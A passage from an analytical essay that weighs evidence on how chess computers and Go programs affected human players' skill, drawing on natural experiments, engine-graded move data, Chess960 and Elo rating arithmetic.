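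The calculation assumes that both averages cover the same games and that those games reached move 180. Some must have ended sooner, since a quarter of the games in the Korean data had 176 moves or fewer. The calculation also treats a percentage point of win rate as equally valuable throughout the game, although its value varies. The result is sensitive to small errors. If the true average over 180 moves were 0.040, the later gain would fall to 0.007 per move, and at 0.034 it would be zero.

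The calculation also doesn't show where in the game the later gain occurred. If all of it came between moves 31 and 100, the gain would be about 0.04 per move in that range and zero afterwards, which would agree with Shin, Kim and Kim. Neither study gives good reason to think that professionals' play after move 100 improved.

These are also differences between age groups, and older players improved too. If later moves gained a tenth as much as opening moves across the whole profession, the improvement after move 30 would be about 0.07 percentage points per move, or roughly 5 points of win rate per player by move 180. The one-tenth figure is a guess to give an idea of the scale.

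The gain in the opening is well supported, but much of it could be memory. The later gain is small and uncertain, but would be harder to explain by memory. Together, they suggest that the average professional gained perhaps one or two points of territory a game, compared with the roughly 17 points that Shin Jin-seo's two extra stones were worth against KataGo. The best players may have gained more. The blogger doubts that professionals have improved on average but knows individual players who clearly have, and a few exceptional learners could raise the highest level of human play without changing the average much.

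## Players with more and less access to machines

Professional Go openings improved soon after strong programs became available, but the timing alone doesn't prove that the programs caused the improvement. Professionals may have trained harder after the shock of AlphaGo's victory, for example, or learned more from one another online. The flat trend before 2017 makes a coincidence less likely, though a graph of one group of players can't show how they would have played without AI.

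Comparing players with more and less access to the machines gives some idea of how much players would have improved without them. Suppose players who can buy a chess computer gain 30 rating points over a decade, while similar players who can't buy one gain 19. The 19 points include the effect of anything that helped both groups equally, such as better books, which leaves 11 points for the computer. This method, called *difference-in-differences*, assumes that the two groups would have improved equally without the computer. Researchers can't observe that, but they can check whether the two groups' ratings moved together before the computer was available.

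Comparing players who use an engine with players who don't is less reliable, because players choose how much to use one. *Who Benefits from AI?* (2024) found that chess players who sought more AI feedback between games were more likely to repeat the same opening. The feedback may have led them to specialise, or players already working on one opening may have wanted more feedback on it. Most of the comparisons below therefore rely on something players did not choose with AI in mind, such as their country, their age or a period of military service.

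### Home chess computers and the Iron Curtain

The first home chess computer went on sale in the West in 1977. Soviet industry made no competitive equivalent, and a Western trade embargo made imports almost impossible, so Soviet players had to wait until about 1989. In *Training with AI*, Gaessler and Piezunka (2023) used this delay to measure how the machines affected tournament players. The published article covers more than 20,000 players and half a million games, according to INSEAD Knowledge's *How AI Can Improve Human Performance*. The estimates below come from their working paper, whose main tables cover 19,285 players between 1970 and 2000. Its introduction mentions a larger sample of 50,000 players and 1.6 million games, which the tables do not use.

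The players ranged from strong club players, rated about 1,800 Elo, to the world's best. The working paper compares each player's ratings over time and adjusts for age and calendar year. Access to chess computers raised a player's rating by about 11 Elo points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 17. By the Elo formula, a player who gains 11 Elo points would be expected to score about 1.6 more game points in a hundred games against a previously equal opponent.

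Western and Soviet ratings followed similar paths before 1977. Western players then pulled ahead, but their advantage disappeared after 1989, when Soviet players could get chess computers too. This timing makes many explanations other than computer access less plausible. For instance, a lasting improvement in Western chess teaching would have kept helping Western players after 1989. However, the end of the Cold War changed much else for Soviet players, including how easily they could travel to tournaments abroad.

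The 11-point gain is the average effect of living where chess computers were on sale. The researchers did not know which players owned one. A 1987 market survey estimated that about 1.5 million of West Germany's 9 million chess players owned one, though most of the 9 million played only occasionally. If half of Western tournament players trained with a computer and the others gained nothing, the average gain per user would be about 22 points.

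Results of games between Western and Soviet players suggest a larger effect. With access to computers, players' win rate in these games was 6 percentage points higher. That equals about 21 Elo points if all the extra wins would otherwise have been draws, and about 42 if they would have been losses. The effect may be larger here partly because two Western players who have both improved gain no rating points from playing each other. But the published list of adjustments for this estimate doesn't include opponent strength, so a change in which players travelled abroad could also have affected it.

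The evidence from the moves is weaker. Stockfish graded 21 million of them, starting at White's twelfth move to leave out the opening. Average centipawn loss fell by 0.36 with access to computers, but the uncertainty was nearly as large as the estimate. The improvement was clearer when the player had White, at 0.71 centipawns. Early machines always opened the same way as White, so people usually took White against them and probably got more practice on that side. The larger improvement with White therefore fits the idea that the computers were responsible, but the difference between White and Black was not statistically significant.

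### Which chess players gained

Gaessler and Piezunka also compared each player's rating with that of the strongest machine on sale that year. Players weaker than the machine gained more, and the gain grew as machines improved. The estimated effect shrank when the researchers added 250 or 500 points to the machines' ratings. This would be expected if a machine has to be better than its user to help, because the inflated ratings count some players as weaker than the machine when they were not.

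The working paper estimates a positive effect for players above the machine's level, though a smaller one than for players below it. Its introduction is therefore too strong in describing the benefit as confined to players below that level. The stronger players may have found a weaker computer useful because it was always available. Or something other than computers may have favoured Western players in those years, in which case part of the overall 11 points did not come from computers either. The weaker players' extra gain is better evidence, because it remains when the researchers compare players only with others from the same region in the same year.

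If weaker players gain more, ratings should move closer together. Between 1980 and 1988, the standard deviation of ratings grew in both regions, but it grew less in Western Europe (7 points) than in the Soviet Union (15 points). Over the same years, the average rating rose by 7 points in Western Europe and fell by 19 in the Soviet Union. Because Elo ratings are relative, some of the Western gain may reflect a Soviet decline.

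The computers seem to have helped partly by replacing human opponents. The benefit was about a quarter smaller in countries with one standard deviation more chess events per player. Players with access to a suitable machine also entered fewer tournaments. Both results fit this explanation, though the number of events is only a rough measure of how easily a player could find a good practice partner.

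Players with access to computers gained less from their opponents' blunders. Gaessler and Piezunka counted a move as a blunder if its centipawn loss was in the worst tenth. An opponent's blunder raised the chance of winning by 32 percentage points for players without access and by just under 30 for those with it. They explain the difference by arguing that computers rarely make careless mistakes, so people who train with them get less practice at punishing such mistakes.

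A simpler possibility is that a player who is already more likely to win has less to gain from an opponent's mistake. In the same estimates, access to a computer raised the chance of winning both in games without a blunder, by about 8 percentage points, and in games with one, by 5. The small difference between 32 and 30 is therefore weak evidence that computer-trained players had failed to learn something.

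### Younger and older Go professionals

Strong Go programs were free and spread quickly, and no barrier like the Iron Curtain kept them from some players. Choi and colleagues therefore had no group of professionals known to have gone without the programs, so they compared players under 27, the median age, with older ones, assuming that younger players used the programs more.

Before February 2017 the quality of the two groups' opening moves followed the same trend. Afterwards the younger players improved more than the older ones, by 0.20 to 0.27 percentage points of win rate per move, depending on which differences between players the estimate adjusts for. When the players are split into three age groups, the youngest third improved by 0.34 points more than the oldest, and the middle third by 0.25 points more.

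These differences are much smaller than the average improvement of 0.756 points because older players improved too. Younger players account for 62 per cent of the entries in the data, so the 0.20 estimate implies gains of roughly 0.83 points for them and 0.63 for older players. Comparing the groups subtracts the older players' 0.63 points from the younger players' gain, even if AI caused the whole gain. The comparison supports an effect of at least 0.2 points, provided that younger players used the programs more, rather than just being quicker to copy new fashions, including AlphaGo's published moves.

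The improvement was largest in games between two younger players and smallest in games between two older ones. Choi and colleagues take this as further evidence of learning from AI. The pattern is also consistent with players memorising openings, since a prepared sequence lasts longer when both players know it.

A comparison by country gave a similar result, with Chinese and Korean professionals improving more than Japanese ones. AlphaGo had played its famous matches in Korea and China, and an expert told the researchers that Japanese players adopted the programs more slowly, partly because they regard Go as an art. The researchers also used Google searches for AlphaGo, which scored 100 in China, 92 in South Korea and 4 in Japan. These searches are a poor measure of training with Leela, especially in mainland China, where Google's search engine is blocked.

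Go professionals of every level improved their opening play. The largest reduction in average loss per move during the period was 44.8 per cent for the top tenth, a group of over a hundred players, and 49.3 per cent for the bottom fifth. Because the weaker players lost more per move at the start, the gap between the groups narrowed in absolute terms. Unlike the home chess computers, the new Go programs were stronger than everyone who used them, which would explain why the best professionals gained nearly as much as the weakest in percentage terms.

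### What the younger players' gain was worth in wins

Younger players won 53.1 per cent of their games against older opponents in 2015–2016 and 58.5 per cent in 2017–2019. By the Elo formula, their lead grew by about 38 points, from about 22 to about 60. Some of that growth surely has nothing to do with AI, since young professionals usually get stronger with experience while many older ones decline.

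After adjusting for rankings and for the individual players, Choi and colleagues estimate a gain of 2.4 percentage points. Starting from an even game, the conversion is

D = 400 × log₁₀(0.524 / 0.476) ≈ 17 Elo points

The statistical uncertainty is wide, from about 4 to 29 points. The estimate may also be too low, because players who improve by studying with AI rise in the ranking, and adjusting for ranking removes part of that improvement. But the adjustments may not remove all the effects of ageing. Younger professionals plausibly gained between 17 and 38 points on older ones, though not all of that need be due to AI.

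Better openings explain only a small part of the gain. Each point of opening quality comes with 2.6 percentage points more wins, so the younger players' extra 0.20 points should add about half a percentage point to their win rate, or 4 Elo points. Choi and colleagues estimate that 19 per cent of the gain comes through opening quality. The rest could come from better play later in the game, which their main measure leaves out, from openings that suited the younger players without scoring better with the engine, or from causes unrelated to AI. The extra wins are therefore fairly weak evidence that professionals learned more than openings.

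### Korean professionals in military service

South Korean men must serve in the military for 18 to 24 months before they turn 29. Shin and colleagues used official service records to find professionals who had been without Go programs for at least six months. These players were mostly confined to their bases, with short leave every other month, and could play in a tournament at most once a month.

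Other professionals made clearly better moves in most months after Leela Zero's release. For those in service, the estimates show a significant improvement in only one month, April 2018.

Comparing conscripted players with other players is closer to a comparison of access than splitting players by age, because conscription doesn't depend on a player's attitude to computers. Soldiers also lose teachers, practice partners and most of their tournaments, but this was true before 2017 too. If those losses fully explained why soldiers fell behind, they should already have been falling behind before Leela Zero's release, and the release should have made no difference.

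The comparison is still limited because few professionals are in the military in any one month, so a modest improvement among them could easily fail to reach statistical significance. The players outside the military also include women and older men, who may differ from conscripts in other ways. Even so, this is the best evidence that Go professionals needed access to a strong program to improve, and not just knowledge of AlphaGo.

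*Can Artificial Intelligence Improve Gender Equality?* studied a natural experiment in which AI trainers replaced some human teachers of a strategic board game, so here too the learners did not choose whether to use AI. A post in LSE Business Review indicates that the game was Go. Results improved for both boys and girls. The pupils were not professionals, so the result provides little evidence about the upper end of human skill.

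### Machines have to be stronger than the people they teach

Crazy Stone, the weaker Go program of 2015, did not improve professionals' play. Choi and colleagues contrast this with chess, where computers with similar ratings had helped people improve. But the two results agree quite well, because ratings in the two games are not on the same scale, and how much a machine helps depends on its strength relative to its users. A chess computer rated 2,000 could beat many of the tournament players in the chess study. Crazy Stone, rated about the same, was some 1,800 points below the best Go players and of little use to professionals.

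The Crazy Stone result is not conclusive, though. Professionals had the program for at most about two years before Leela arrived, whereas the Western advantage in chess kept growing through the 1980s as more people bought computers and the machines improved.

| | Chess, Gaessler and Piezunka | Go, Choi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | Home computers, at first no better than amateurs | Leela and later programs, stronger than any professional |
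| Groups compared | Western Europe and the Soviet Union | Professionals under and over 27 |
| Advantage of the group with more access | About 11 Elo points | About 17 Elo points |
| Who gained | Mainly players weaker than the best machine on sale | All levels, the weakest slightly more |
| Moves graded | From White's twelfth move onwards | First 30 moves of the game |

The 11 points in chess and the 17 points in Go measure different things. In chess, one group had almost no access to computers, although many people in the other group never bought one. In Go, both groups had access, so the estimate captures only how much more the younger players gained. The full effect on Go professionals is probably larger than 17 points. It also appeared within three years, while the chess figure is an average over more than a decade.

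Chess computers were already raising human skill from the late 1970s, almost two decades before Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, so no year close to that match is a clean "before AI" baseline. But the gain went mainly to players well below the top. Anatoly Karpov and Kasparov, the two world champions during the years when only the West had chess computers, were both Soviet. Vladimir Kramnik, a later world champion, has recalled growing up in Russia without a strong computer to practise against.

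If a machine has to be stronger than its user to be a useful opponent, the champion is the last player it can help. According to AI Impacts, no chess program on sale was stronger than the best human until 2006. Practice games against computers are therefore unlikely to have raised the level of the best human players much before then. Champions could still use a weaker machine in other ways, such as checking their analysis for mistakes.

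## Chess preparation and a century of graded chess moves

Chess champions used computers to prepare for games well before computers could beat them. Vladimir Kramnik, who became world champion in 2000, describes this in the foreword to Müller and Schaeffer's *Man Versus Machine* (2018). At first he used computers only to look up old games. In 1995 he helped Kasparov prepare for a title match against Viswanathan Anand and saw how much Kasparov relied on computers. From then on Kramnik ran his own analysis through a program, mostly to catch blunders. The programs of the time played worse than he did, but they found simple mistakes that he and even Kasparov had missed.

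This work before the game is called *preparation*. *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex* (Barthelemy, 2025) reports that the first 15 to 20 moves of a top-level game often follow lines that players already know. As in Go, some of the improvement in elite chess could therefore come from memorization.

### Preparing with and without an engine

As a young player in Russia, Kramnik copied out important games, wrote notes in printed opening books and had to find people willing to practise with him. To prepare for a particular opponent, a professional would collect that player's games from magazines and tournament bulletins and look for weak points. Müller and Schaeffer give two former champions as examples. It made sense to play quietly against Mikhail Tal, who thrived on complications, and to complicate the game against Tigran Petrosian, who was best in quiet positions. The professional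 and a helper, known as a second, then moved pieces around a board to look for improvements on known play. If they overlooked a good reply, they might find out only when the opponent played it.

A top player today goes through roughly these steps:

1. Search a database of millions of games for everything the opponent has played recently, and see which openings come up with each colour.
2. Choose a line that the opponent is likely to allow and may not know well.
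3. Run an engine on the important positions, often for hours, and save its best moves and their evaluations.
4. Look for a *novelty*, a move nobody has played in that position, which the engine accepts as sound and a person would find awkward to meet.
5. Memorise the move, along with answers to all the sensible replies.
6. Keep it secret until an important game. Once someone has played it, every rival can find it in a database and check it with an engine.

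The engine's first choice is often the wrong move for step 4. Ismail (2023), in *Human and Machine Intelligence in n-Person Games with Partial Knowledge*, points out that all elite players prepare with engines, so they tend to know the top recommendations, and games that follow them often end in draws. Younger grandmasters now deliberately pick moves that engines rate second-best, according to TechSpot's *AI has mastered chess, so humans are changing the rules*. An engine's evaluation is based on perfect play from both sides and doesn't reflect how hard a position is for a person. Barthelemy's *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) similarly notes that two positions can have the same evaluation even though one is easy to play and the other requires a series of precise moves.

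A player who gives up ten centipawns to set the opponent a difficult problem may have made the best practical choice, but an engine will grade the move as a small error. Average move quality as graded by engines could therefore stay flat, or even fall, while players get better at beating people.

Players gained these tools over about thirty years. They had electronic databases in the 1980s and useful blunder-checkers by the mid-1990s. In 2001 Kramnik used the program Fritz on his laptop to go through Deep Blue's 1997 games against Kasparov, and was shocked to find that Fritz seemed to play slightly better. He drew a match with a version of Fritz in 2002 and lost one in 2006. According to AI Impacts, the program Rybka also reached a rating of 2902 in 2006, compared with 2851 for Kasparov, the highest-rated human. By the Elo formula, a player of Kasparov's strength could still have expected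 to score about 43 points in a hundred games against Rybka. Kramnik thinks people had no chance against programs by around 2010.

DeepMind published ten games by its neural-network engine, AlphaZero, in December 2017 and about 200 more a year later. By then, players could also run Leela Chess Zero, its open-source counterpart. Stockfish added a neural network in 2020.

*Cultural transmission of move choice in chess* shows that players opened the game with the same few moves in nearly constant proportions from 1971 to 2019. But in some positions a few moves later, their choices changed a great deal.

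### The march of the rook's pawn

One of AlphaZero's best-known ideas is to push a pawn at the edge of the board towards the enemy king. Suppose Black has castled and the king stands on g8 behind pawns on f7, g6 and h7. White advances a pawn from h2 to h4, h5 and then h6. Beginners learn to avoid such moves because they use up time and can expose their own king. While the pawn is on h6, Black's king cannot move to g7, so a white queen or rook that reaches Black's back row may give checkmate. The pawn is still useful after most of the pieces have gone, because if Black loses the pawn on h7, White's pawn is two steps from becoming a queen.

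Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan described the plan in their January 2019 book on AlphaZero's games. The Danish grandmaster Bent Larsen was pushing rook's pawns decades before AlphaZero, but its games provided evidence that the plan works in more positions than most players had thought, and against very strong defence.

Magnus Carlsen, then the world champion, called AlphaZero his hero in June 2019 and said, "I have become a very different player in terms of style." *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) describes how he began to give up material for active pieces and long-term pressure. From July 2018 to October 2020 he went 125 games without a loss, winning 42 and drawing 83.

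But his moves did not come closer to the engine's. Bilalić and colleagues graded Carlsen's games and found that 2018 and 2019 were among his best years, though he had played slightly more accurately in 2012 and 2013, before AlphaZero existed. So AlphaZero seems to have changed Carlsen's style without making his moves more accurate. He may still have become harder to beat, if the new style led his opponents into more mistakes.

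Whether the rook's pawn plan works depends on where the other pieces are, so a player has to recognise when to use it and can't learn it as a fixed sequence of moves. In this it resembles the rules of thumb that Go players pick up from engine reviews, and it could improve play in positions the player has never studied.

### Getting away from preparation

Some players respond to all this preparation by choosing an offbeat opening and accepting a slightly worse position, hoping to reach one that neither side has studied. Even an opening that gives up White's whole starting advantage loses only 0.28 pawns, by Stockfish's evaluation. Carlsen has also turned towards faster games, where people make more mistakes and, TechSpot reports, preparation matters less.

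A more radical answer is to shuffle the pieces. In *Chess960*, also called Fischer random or freestyle chess, a random draw decides how the pieces stand on each player's back row. The bishops must be on squares of opposite colours and the king must be somewhere between the rooks. There are 4 × 4 ways to place the bishops, then 6 squares for the queen and 10 ways to place the two knights. The last three squares have to hold rook, king and rook in that order. This gives

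4 × 4 × 6 × 10 = 960

starting positions. The former world champion Bobby Fischer proposed the rules in 1996, and chess's governing body, FIDE, added them to its laws in 2008.

Elite players have adopted freestyle chess. On the 2025 Freestyle Chess Grand Slam Tour, Vincent Keymer won in Weissenhaus, Carlsen in Paris and Levon Aronian in Las Vegas. In 2026, Pranav Venkatesh qualified for the next FIDE world championship by topping the standings after 19 weeks of online play (ChessBase, *Pranav Venkatesh and Anna Muzychuk qualify*, 2026). By August, five players had qualified for the open event, with three places left (ChessBase, *Road to Weissenhaus 2027*, 2026).

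Carlsen still tops the ordinary rating list and also holds the freestyle title, which suggests that he does not owe his lead to memorised openings. But he is only one player, and short knockout matches involve a lot of luck. A better test would compare many players' results in the two forms of chess. A player who scores much better from the normal starting position than from shuffled ones, against the same opponents, probably owes part of the difference to preparation.

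Shuffling the starting pieces, as Chess960 does, does not eliminate the role of memory. In *The Memory Premium*, Salant, Spenkuch and Almog (2025) studied almost 150,000 experienced Lichess players in their first game of Chess960. These players were about four percentage points more likely to open with a move they had already used in ordinary chess than with an equally good unfamiliar one. This is a large effect, since the average move had only about a 5 per cent chance of being chosen. The effect shrank with practice but levelled off at 2.5 percentage points after about 25 games.

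These players were mostly amateurs, and grandmasters may rely less on familiar first moves. On average, the players did better when they chose a familiar move, except in starting positions that looked least like normal chess. Shuffling the pieces therefore removes long memorised sequences but leaves players their general knowledge of what tends to work. That is probably the right way to separate preparation from skill at the board.

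The starting positions also differ in how demanding they are. For each of the first 20 half-moves, Barthelemy compares the engine's best move with its second-best. A clear gap adds almost nothing to the starting position's score, and a near tie adds as much as one bit. The totals range from 2.6 to 17.2 bits. Barthelemy reads a high total as difficulty, but when two moves are nearly tied, choosing the second barely weakens the player's position, so the score partly measures how much freedom the players have. Either way, researchers who grade Chess960 games need to allow for the starting position, because easy ones could make the play look better than it was.

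Comparing older and newer games of Chess960, which shuffles the starting position, would be the most informative test. Grandmasters were already playing Chess960 in Mainz in the early 2000s. If one engine graded those games and Chess960 games from 2025 played at a similar speed, memorised openings could not explain an improvement. Nobody seems to have done this. It still would not give a baseline from before AI, since grandmasters were using engines by 2001.

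### 24,000 games from 1890 to 2014

The longest series of graded chess moves comes from research on ageing. *Life cycle patterns of cognitive performance over the long run* (Strittmatter, Sunde and Zegners, 2020) compares each move in more than 24,000 tournament games from 1890 to 2014 with a chess engine's best move. The games contain over 1.6 million graded moves, or about 33 per player per game. Every game included someone who was world champion at some point, so the results describe champions over their whole careers, including their early years, and the opponents they faced. Medical Xpress (2020) counts 20 champions and 4,274 opponents.

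The engine was Stockfish 8, rated above 3,200. Nautilus' *Scientists Analyzed 24,000 Chess Matches to Understand Cognition* (2020) explains that the researchers left out *book moves*, the well-studied moves at the beginning and end of a game, because players make them from memory.

Leaving out book moves is sensible, but it does not remove the effect of preparation. A novelty that a player found at home with an engine is not in any book, so it counts as skill at the board. A player who plays 15 moves from memory also has more time to think about the 16th. A modern list of book moves may treat early players unfairly. If someone worked out a good opening move at the board in 1900 and it has since become standard, it drops out of the data, while that player's weaker moves remain.

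In *Chess and scientific research*, Schulz (2020), an editor at the chess publisher ChessBase, similarly objects that opening theory was hardly developed when the series began, so later players started with far more knowledge. Schulz also thinks computers have greatly improved play over the past thirty years.

The graded moves improved throughout the twentieth century, most steeply in the 1990s. Players born later chose the best move more often than earlier players had at the same age, according to LMU's *Better than our predecessors* (2020). Within a career, move quality rises quickly until the early twenties and peaks at around 35. The decline after that may be steeper than it looks, because players who weaken with age tend to stop competing.

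### Better players, or the same players getting better

Strittmatter and colleagues attribute the long-run change to *cohort effects* rather than *period effects*. A cohort effect is shared by people born around the same time, who might have grown up with better books or computers. A period effect is shared by everyone playing in a given year. The improvement in Go after 2017 was largely a period effect, since existing professionals improved within three years.

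The two explanations are hard to tell apart because a player's age is the year minus their year of birth. If players born ten years later are one point better and nobody changes with age, thirty-year-olds in 2000 will be one point better than thirty-year-olds in 1990, and each player will stay level throughout their career. We would see exactly the same data if everyone gained one point per decade from better tools and lost one point per decade through ageing.

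Researchers need a further assumption, usually about the effect of age, to divide a steady trend between cohorts and periods. A change in the speed of improvement is easier to interpret, so the steeper rise in the 1990s does not depend on that assumption. But the steeper rise could still come from a new generation arriving or from everyone improving at once.

Whether a new tool helps existing players or children mainly affects how soon the human ceiling rises. If it improves existing players, the best player in the world may become stronger within a year or two, but if it mostly helps children, the ceiling may not rise until they grow up. Kramnik's account suggests that both happened in chess. He took up computer analysis as an established grandmaster, and the next generation learned with it from the start.

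### What else changed in the 1990s

Engines were one of several things that could have improved chess play in that decade. Databases spread at the same time, and the internet gave players everywhere access to games and opponents. Kramnik used databases before he used engines. Carlsen grew up in Norway, which had little chess tradition, and Bilalić and colleagues see his rise as a sign that it had become much easier to learn without strong players nearby.

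Like chess players, Go professionals had game databases and online opponents well before 2016, yet their openings barely improved until strong programs arrived. This makes it less likely that databases and the internet were enough to produce the improvement in chess. The evidence is weak, because the two games differ and the Go data could miss progress from one generation to the next.

Children also started serious chess earlier. The record for the youngest grandmaster fell from 15 years and 4 months in 1991 to 12 years and 7 months in 2002. Since then, Abhimanyu Mishra has lowered it by only three months. Strittmatter and colleagues suggest that greater experience could explain the shift towards better play at younger ages. Computers could still be the underlying cause, because they let children gain experience at home.

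More people were competing as well. *Move-by-Move Dynamics of the Advantage in Chess Matches Reveals Population-Level Learning* shows that the numbers of new grandmasters and players at the Chess Olympiad, the main team event, have grown since 1970. A larger pool raises the expected level of the best player even if nobody trains any better. If skill follows a bell curve, the best of 10,000 players is on average about 0.6 standard deviations better than the best of 1,000.

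The games may also have become easier to play well. Analytics India Magazine's *Cognitive Abilities Of Humans Peak At The Age Of 35* reports that the study found positions grew less complex over time and across generations. A player who steers towards simple positions will match the engine more often without being any stronger. In Go, by contrast, professionals moved into more complicated positions after AlphaGo. If anything, engine grades are therefore more likely to exaggerate the improvement in chess than in Go.

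### The top twenty since 1985

Bilalić and colleagues come closer to measuring the best human play, because their main group is the 20 highest-rated players in each year from 1985 to 2021. They also studied the top 20 players under 20 and the top 20 over 65. Stockfish 16 graded 11.6 million moves, including those of the opponents. They kept only games at normal tournament speed and dropped the first ten moves and everything after move 60.

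Move quality among the top 20 was flat until the mid-1990s. It rose slowly until the early 2010s, levelled off, and then fell in 2020 and 2021. The best juniors improved more suddenly, with a jump around 1999. The top 20 showed no distinct jump in the 1990s and no improvement after AlphaZero, so the article's results do not support the claim in its introduction that elite players improved markedly in the late 1990s and the late 2010s.

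The share of moves matching the engine's first choice rose by only about 2 per cent between 1995 and 2010, compared with more than 8 per cent in Strittmatter and colleagues' data. Bilalić and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the studies followed different players. The champions' opponents could be anyone from local rivals to fellow grandmasters, and the mix may have changed over time. The smaller figure is the better guide for the world's best players.

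Extra preparation could explain a gain of that size. Suppose each player has 30 graded moves per game, and the 2 per cent means that two more moves in every hundred match the engine's choice, or 0.6 per game. Suppose also that prepared moves match 90 per cent of the time and other moves 55 per cent. Replacing one unprepared move with a prepared one then adds 0.35 matches, so fewer than two extra prepared moves per game would produce the whole gain. I chose the 90 and 55 per cent only to show the scale, and the point does not depend on the exact figures. The study drops the first ten moves, but known theory often runs to move 15 or 20, so the graded moves can still include preparation.

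The link with engines is equally uncertain. The accuracy of the top 20 had a correlation of 0.75 with the rating of the best available engine, but any two things that both rose over those decades will correlate, so this is weak evidence that one caused the other. The timing is slightly stronger evidence, because elite play began to improve when home programs were becoming strong enough to help elite players, which fits Kramnik's recollection.

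AlphaZero and its successors made no visible difference, probably because they added little to the lead that chess engines already had over people. Bilalić and colleagues put the gain in engine strength at less than 30 Elo points, well below the 130 that Stockfish's developers found for version 12, but either figure is small compared with that lead. In 2015, a grandmaster could already get a better move than their own from an engine in almost any position. Go professionals, by contrast, went from programs that were too weak to teach them anything to superhuman ones in about a year.

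Engines probably had little to do with the fall in 2020 and 2021. Many events moved online during the pandemic, and the economist Christian Seel and co-authors found that professionals play worse online than in person. Bilalić and colleagues also suggest that elite players had got used to faster games. Two years of data are too few to tell whether the drop lasted.

### Champions in title matches

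Ismail's data go up to 2023 and include world championship games since 1886. He measures mistakes by the game points a player loses through them, rather than in centipawns. A win is worth one point, so a player who loses 0.5 points per game has made mistakes that add up to the difference between a win and a draw.

| Player | First became champion | Points lost per title game | Points lost per elite game |
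|---|---|---|---|
| Steinitz | 1886 | 1.30 | |
| Euwe | 1935 | 1.13 | |
| Tal | 1960 | 1.11 | |
| Fischer | 1972 | | 0.75 |
| Kasparov | 1985 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| Anand | 2000 | 0.40 | |
| Carlsen | 2013 | 0.41 | 0.66 |

The last column covers a much larger set of games, including elite tournaments. The losses in title games fell by more than half between Tal and Kasparov, before engines could have helped a champion much. They fell another 0.12 points between Kasparov and Anand, and Carlsen's are practically level with Anand's.

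In the larger set, Carlsen lost 0.05 points less per game than Kasparov. If one of two equal players improved by that much, their expected score would rise from 0.50 to 0.55, which is worth about 35 Elo points. This is a rough estimate of how much the best human play improved from Kasparov to Carlsen. It could be too high if Carlsen's positions were simpler or if he had memorized more engine moves, or too low because he was known for choosing moves that caused his opponents trouble. Ismail's separate score for overall performance, which credits results as well as accuracy, puts Fischer, Kasparov and Carlsen level.

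Ismail's data end in 2023, so these figures leave out the next generation of players. Gukesh Dommaraju became champion in 2024. He and his challenger, Javokhir Sindarov, were both 20 when their title match began in November 2026, according to ChessBase's *World Championship Match* (2026). They were born at about the time Rybka's rating passed Kasparov's.

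## Why ratings can miss an improvement everyone shares

Chess's governing body, FIDE, publishes a rating for every active player each month, so ratings are available beyond the years that researchers have graded. But they can't show whether players as a whole, or even the very top players, have become stronger.

Suppose Anna is rated 2200 and Ben 2000, and they play only each other. Anna scores 76 per cent, which is what the Elo formula predicts for a 200-point gap, so on average neither rating changes. Both then study with a new engine for a year and become 100 points stronger. Each of them would now score 64 per cent against the player they were a year ago. The gap between them is

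(2200 + 100) − (2000 + 100) = 200

which is the same as before. Anna still scores 76 per cent, and the ratings stay at 2200 and 2000.

If Anna had studied and Ben had not, she would score 85 per cent against him. Her rating would rise and his would fall until they were 300 points apart, at 2250 and 1950, so Ben would lose 50 points without playing any worse. Ratings reflect only the part of an improvement that players don't share, so if Anna gained 150 points of strength and Ben 100, their ratings would end up the same as if Anna had gained 50 and Ben nothing.

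The same applies to a pool of thousands of players, because nobody can play last year's version of an opponent. Human-only ratings therefore can't show whether the best human play has improved. Carlsen's record rating of 2882 shows how far he was ahead of the people he played. Engines could have helped him reach it only by helping him more than they helped his rivals, or by changing who was in the pool.

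The rating scale can also change, so ratings can rise without any improvement in play. In March 2024 FIDE raised the ratings of players below 2000 because it was worried that those ratings had sunk too low. Players rated 1700 gained 120 points, and those closer to 2000 gained less.

### What draws add

The rating formula doesn't use all the information in a chess game's three possible results. If two players draw two games or win one each, their scores are the same, so their ratings end up nearly the same either way. Strong players draw more often than weak ones, so if everyone improves together, the share of draws should rise while the ratings stay where they are.

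Ben-Moshe and Genesove looked for this pattern in 3.9 million slow tournament games from March 2015 to November 2023. They left out team and league events, as well as players rated below 1500. Half of the ratings in the data lie between about 1750 and 2150, so the results mostly describe club players, with some masters.

Draws rose from about 24 per cent of games before the pandemic to about 28 per cent from September 2021. Over the same period the median rating fell from 1951 to 1928, and from that change alone we would expect slightly fewer draws. Before the pandemic, the draw rate for players of given ratings had been rising by only about 0.2 percentage points a year.

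About 165,000 of the games are between two people who met both before and after the pandemic, with the same player having White. Among these games, the draw rate rose by 4.0 percentage points after adjusting for changes in the players' ratings, so a change in who was playing doesn't explain the increase.

To express the change in rating points, the researchers looked for the earlier players whose results matched those of later players. A straight line fits well:

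f(R) = 559.9 + 0.792R

For a rating R after the pandemic, f(R) is the earlier rating that went with similar results. When R is 2000, f(R) = 559.9 + 1584, or about 2144, so a player rated 2000 after the pandemic gets results like those of a player rated about 2144 before it.

| Rating after the pandemic | Equivalent rating before | Apparent gain | Draws between two players of this rating, before | After |
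|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1700 | 1906 | 206 | 27% | 29% |
| 2000 | 2144 | 144 | 30% | 35% |
| 2300 | 2382 | 82 | 40% | 45% |

The apparent gain shrinks as ratings rise and reaches zero where f(R) = R, at 559.9 / 0.208, or about 2690. For Carlsen's 2882 the line gives 2842, which would mean that engines had made the best player in the world 40 points weaker. That result comes from extending a line fitted between 1700 and 2300 several hundred points beyond that range, so the study gives no reliable estimate for champions. Even the point of zero gain is uncertain, since other versions of the fit in the same paper put it anywhere from about 2530 to 2790.

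### Did weaker players gain more?

Ben-Moshe and Genesove conclude that lower-rated players improved more. This conclusion is less certain than the rise in draws. The draw rate rose least at the bottom of the range, by 2.4 percentage points for two players rated 1700, compared with 5.8 at 2100. The smaller rise converts to a larger rating gain because, before the pandemic, players rated 1900 hardly drew more often than players rated 1700, so a small rise in draws corresponds to 200 rating points. Near 2300, where draws increase quickly with rating, a rise twice as large corresponds to only 82 rating points.

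Unequal gains should also have changed the ratings, as they did when Anna improved more than Ben. According to the fitted line, a player rated 1850 gained about 62 points more than one rated 2150, so their ratings should have started to converge. They converged only slightly, since compared with the usual pattern over three years, players who began in the 1800s ended up 6 points higher and those who began in the 2100s ended up 2 points lower.

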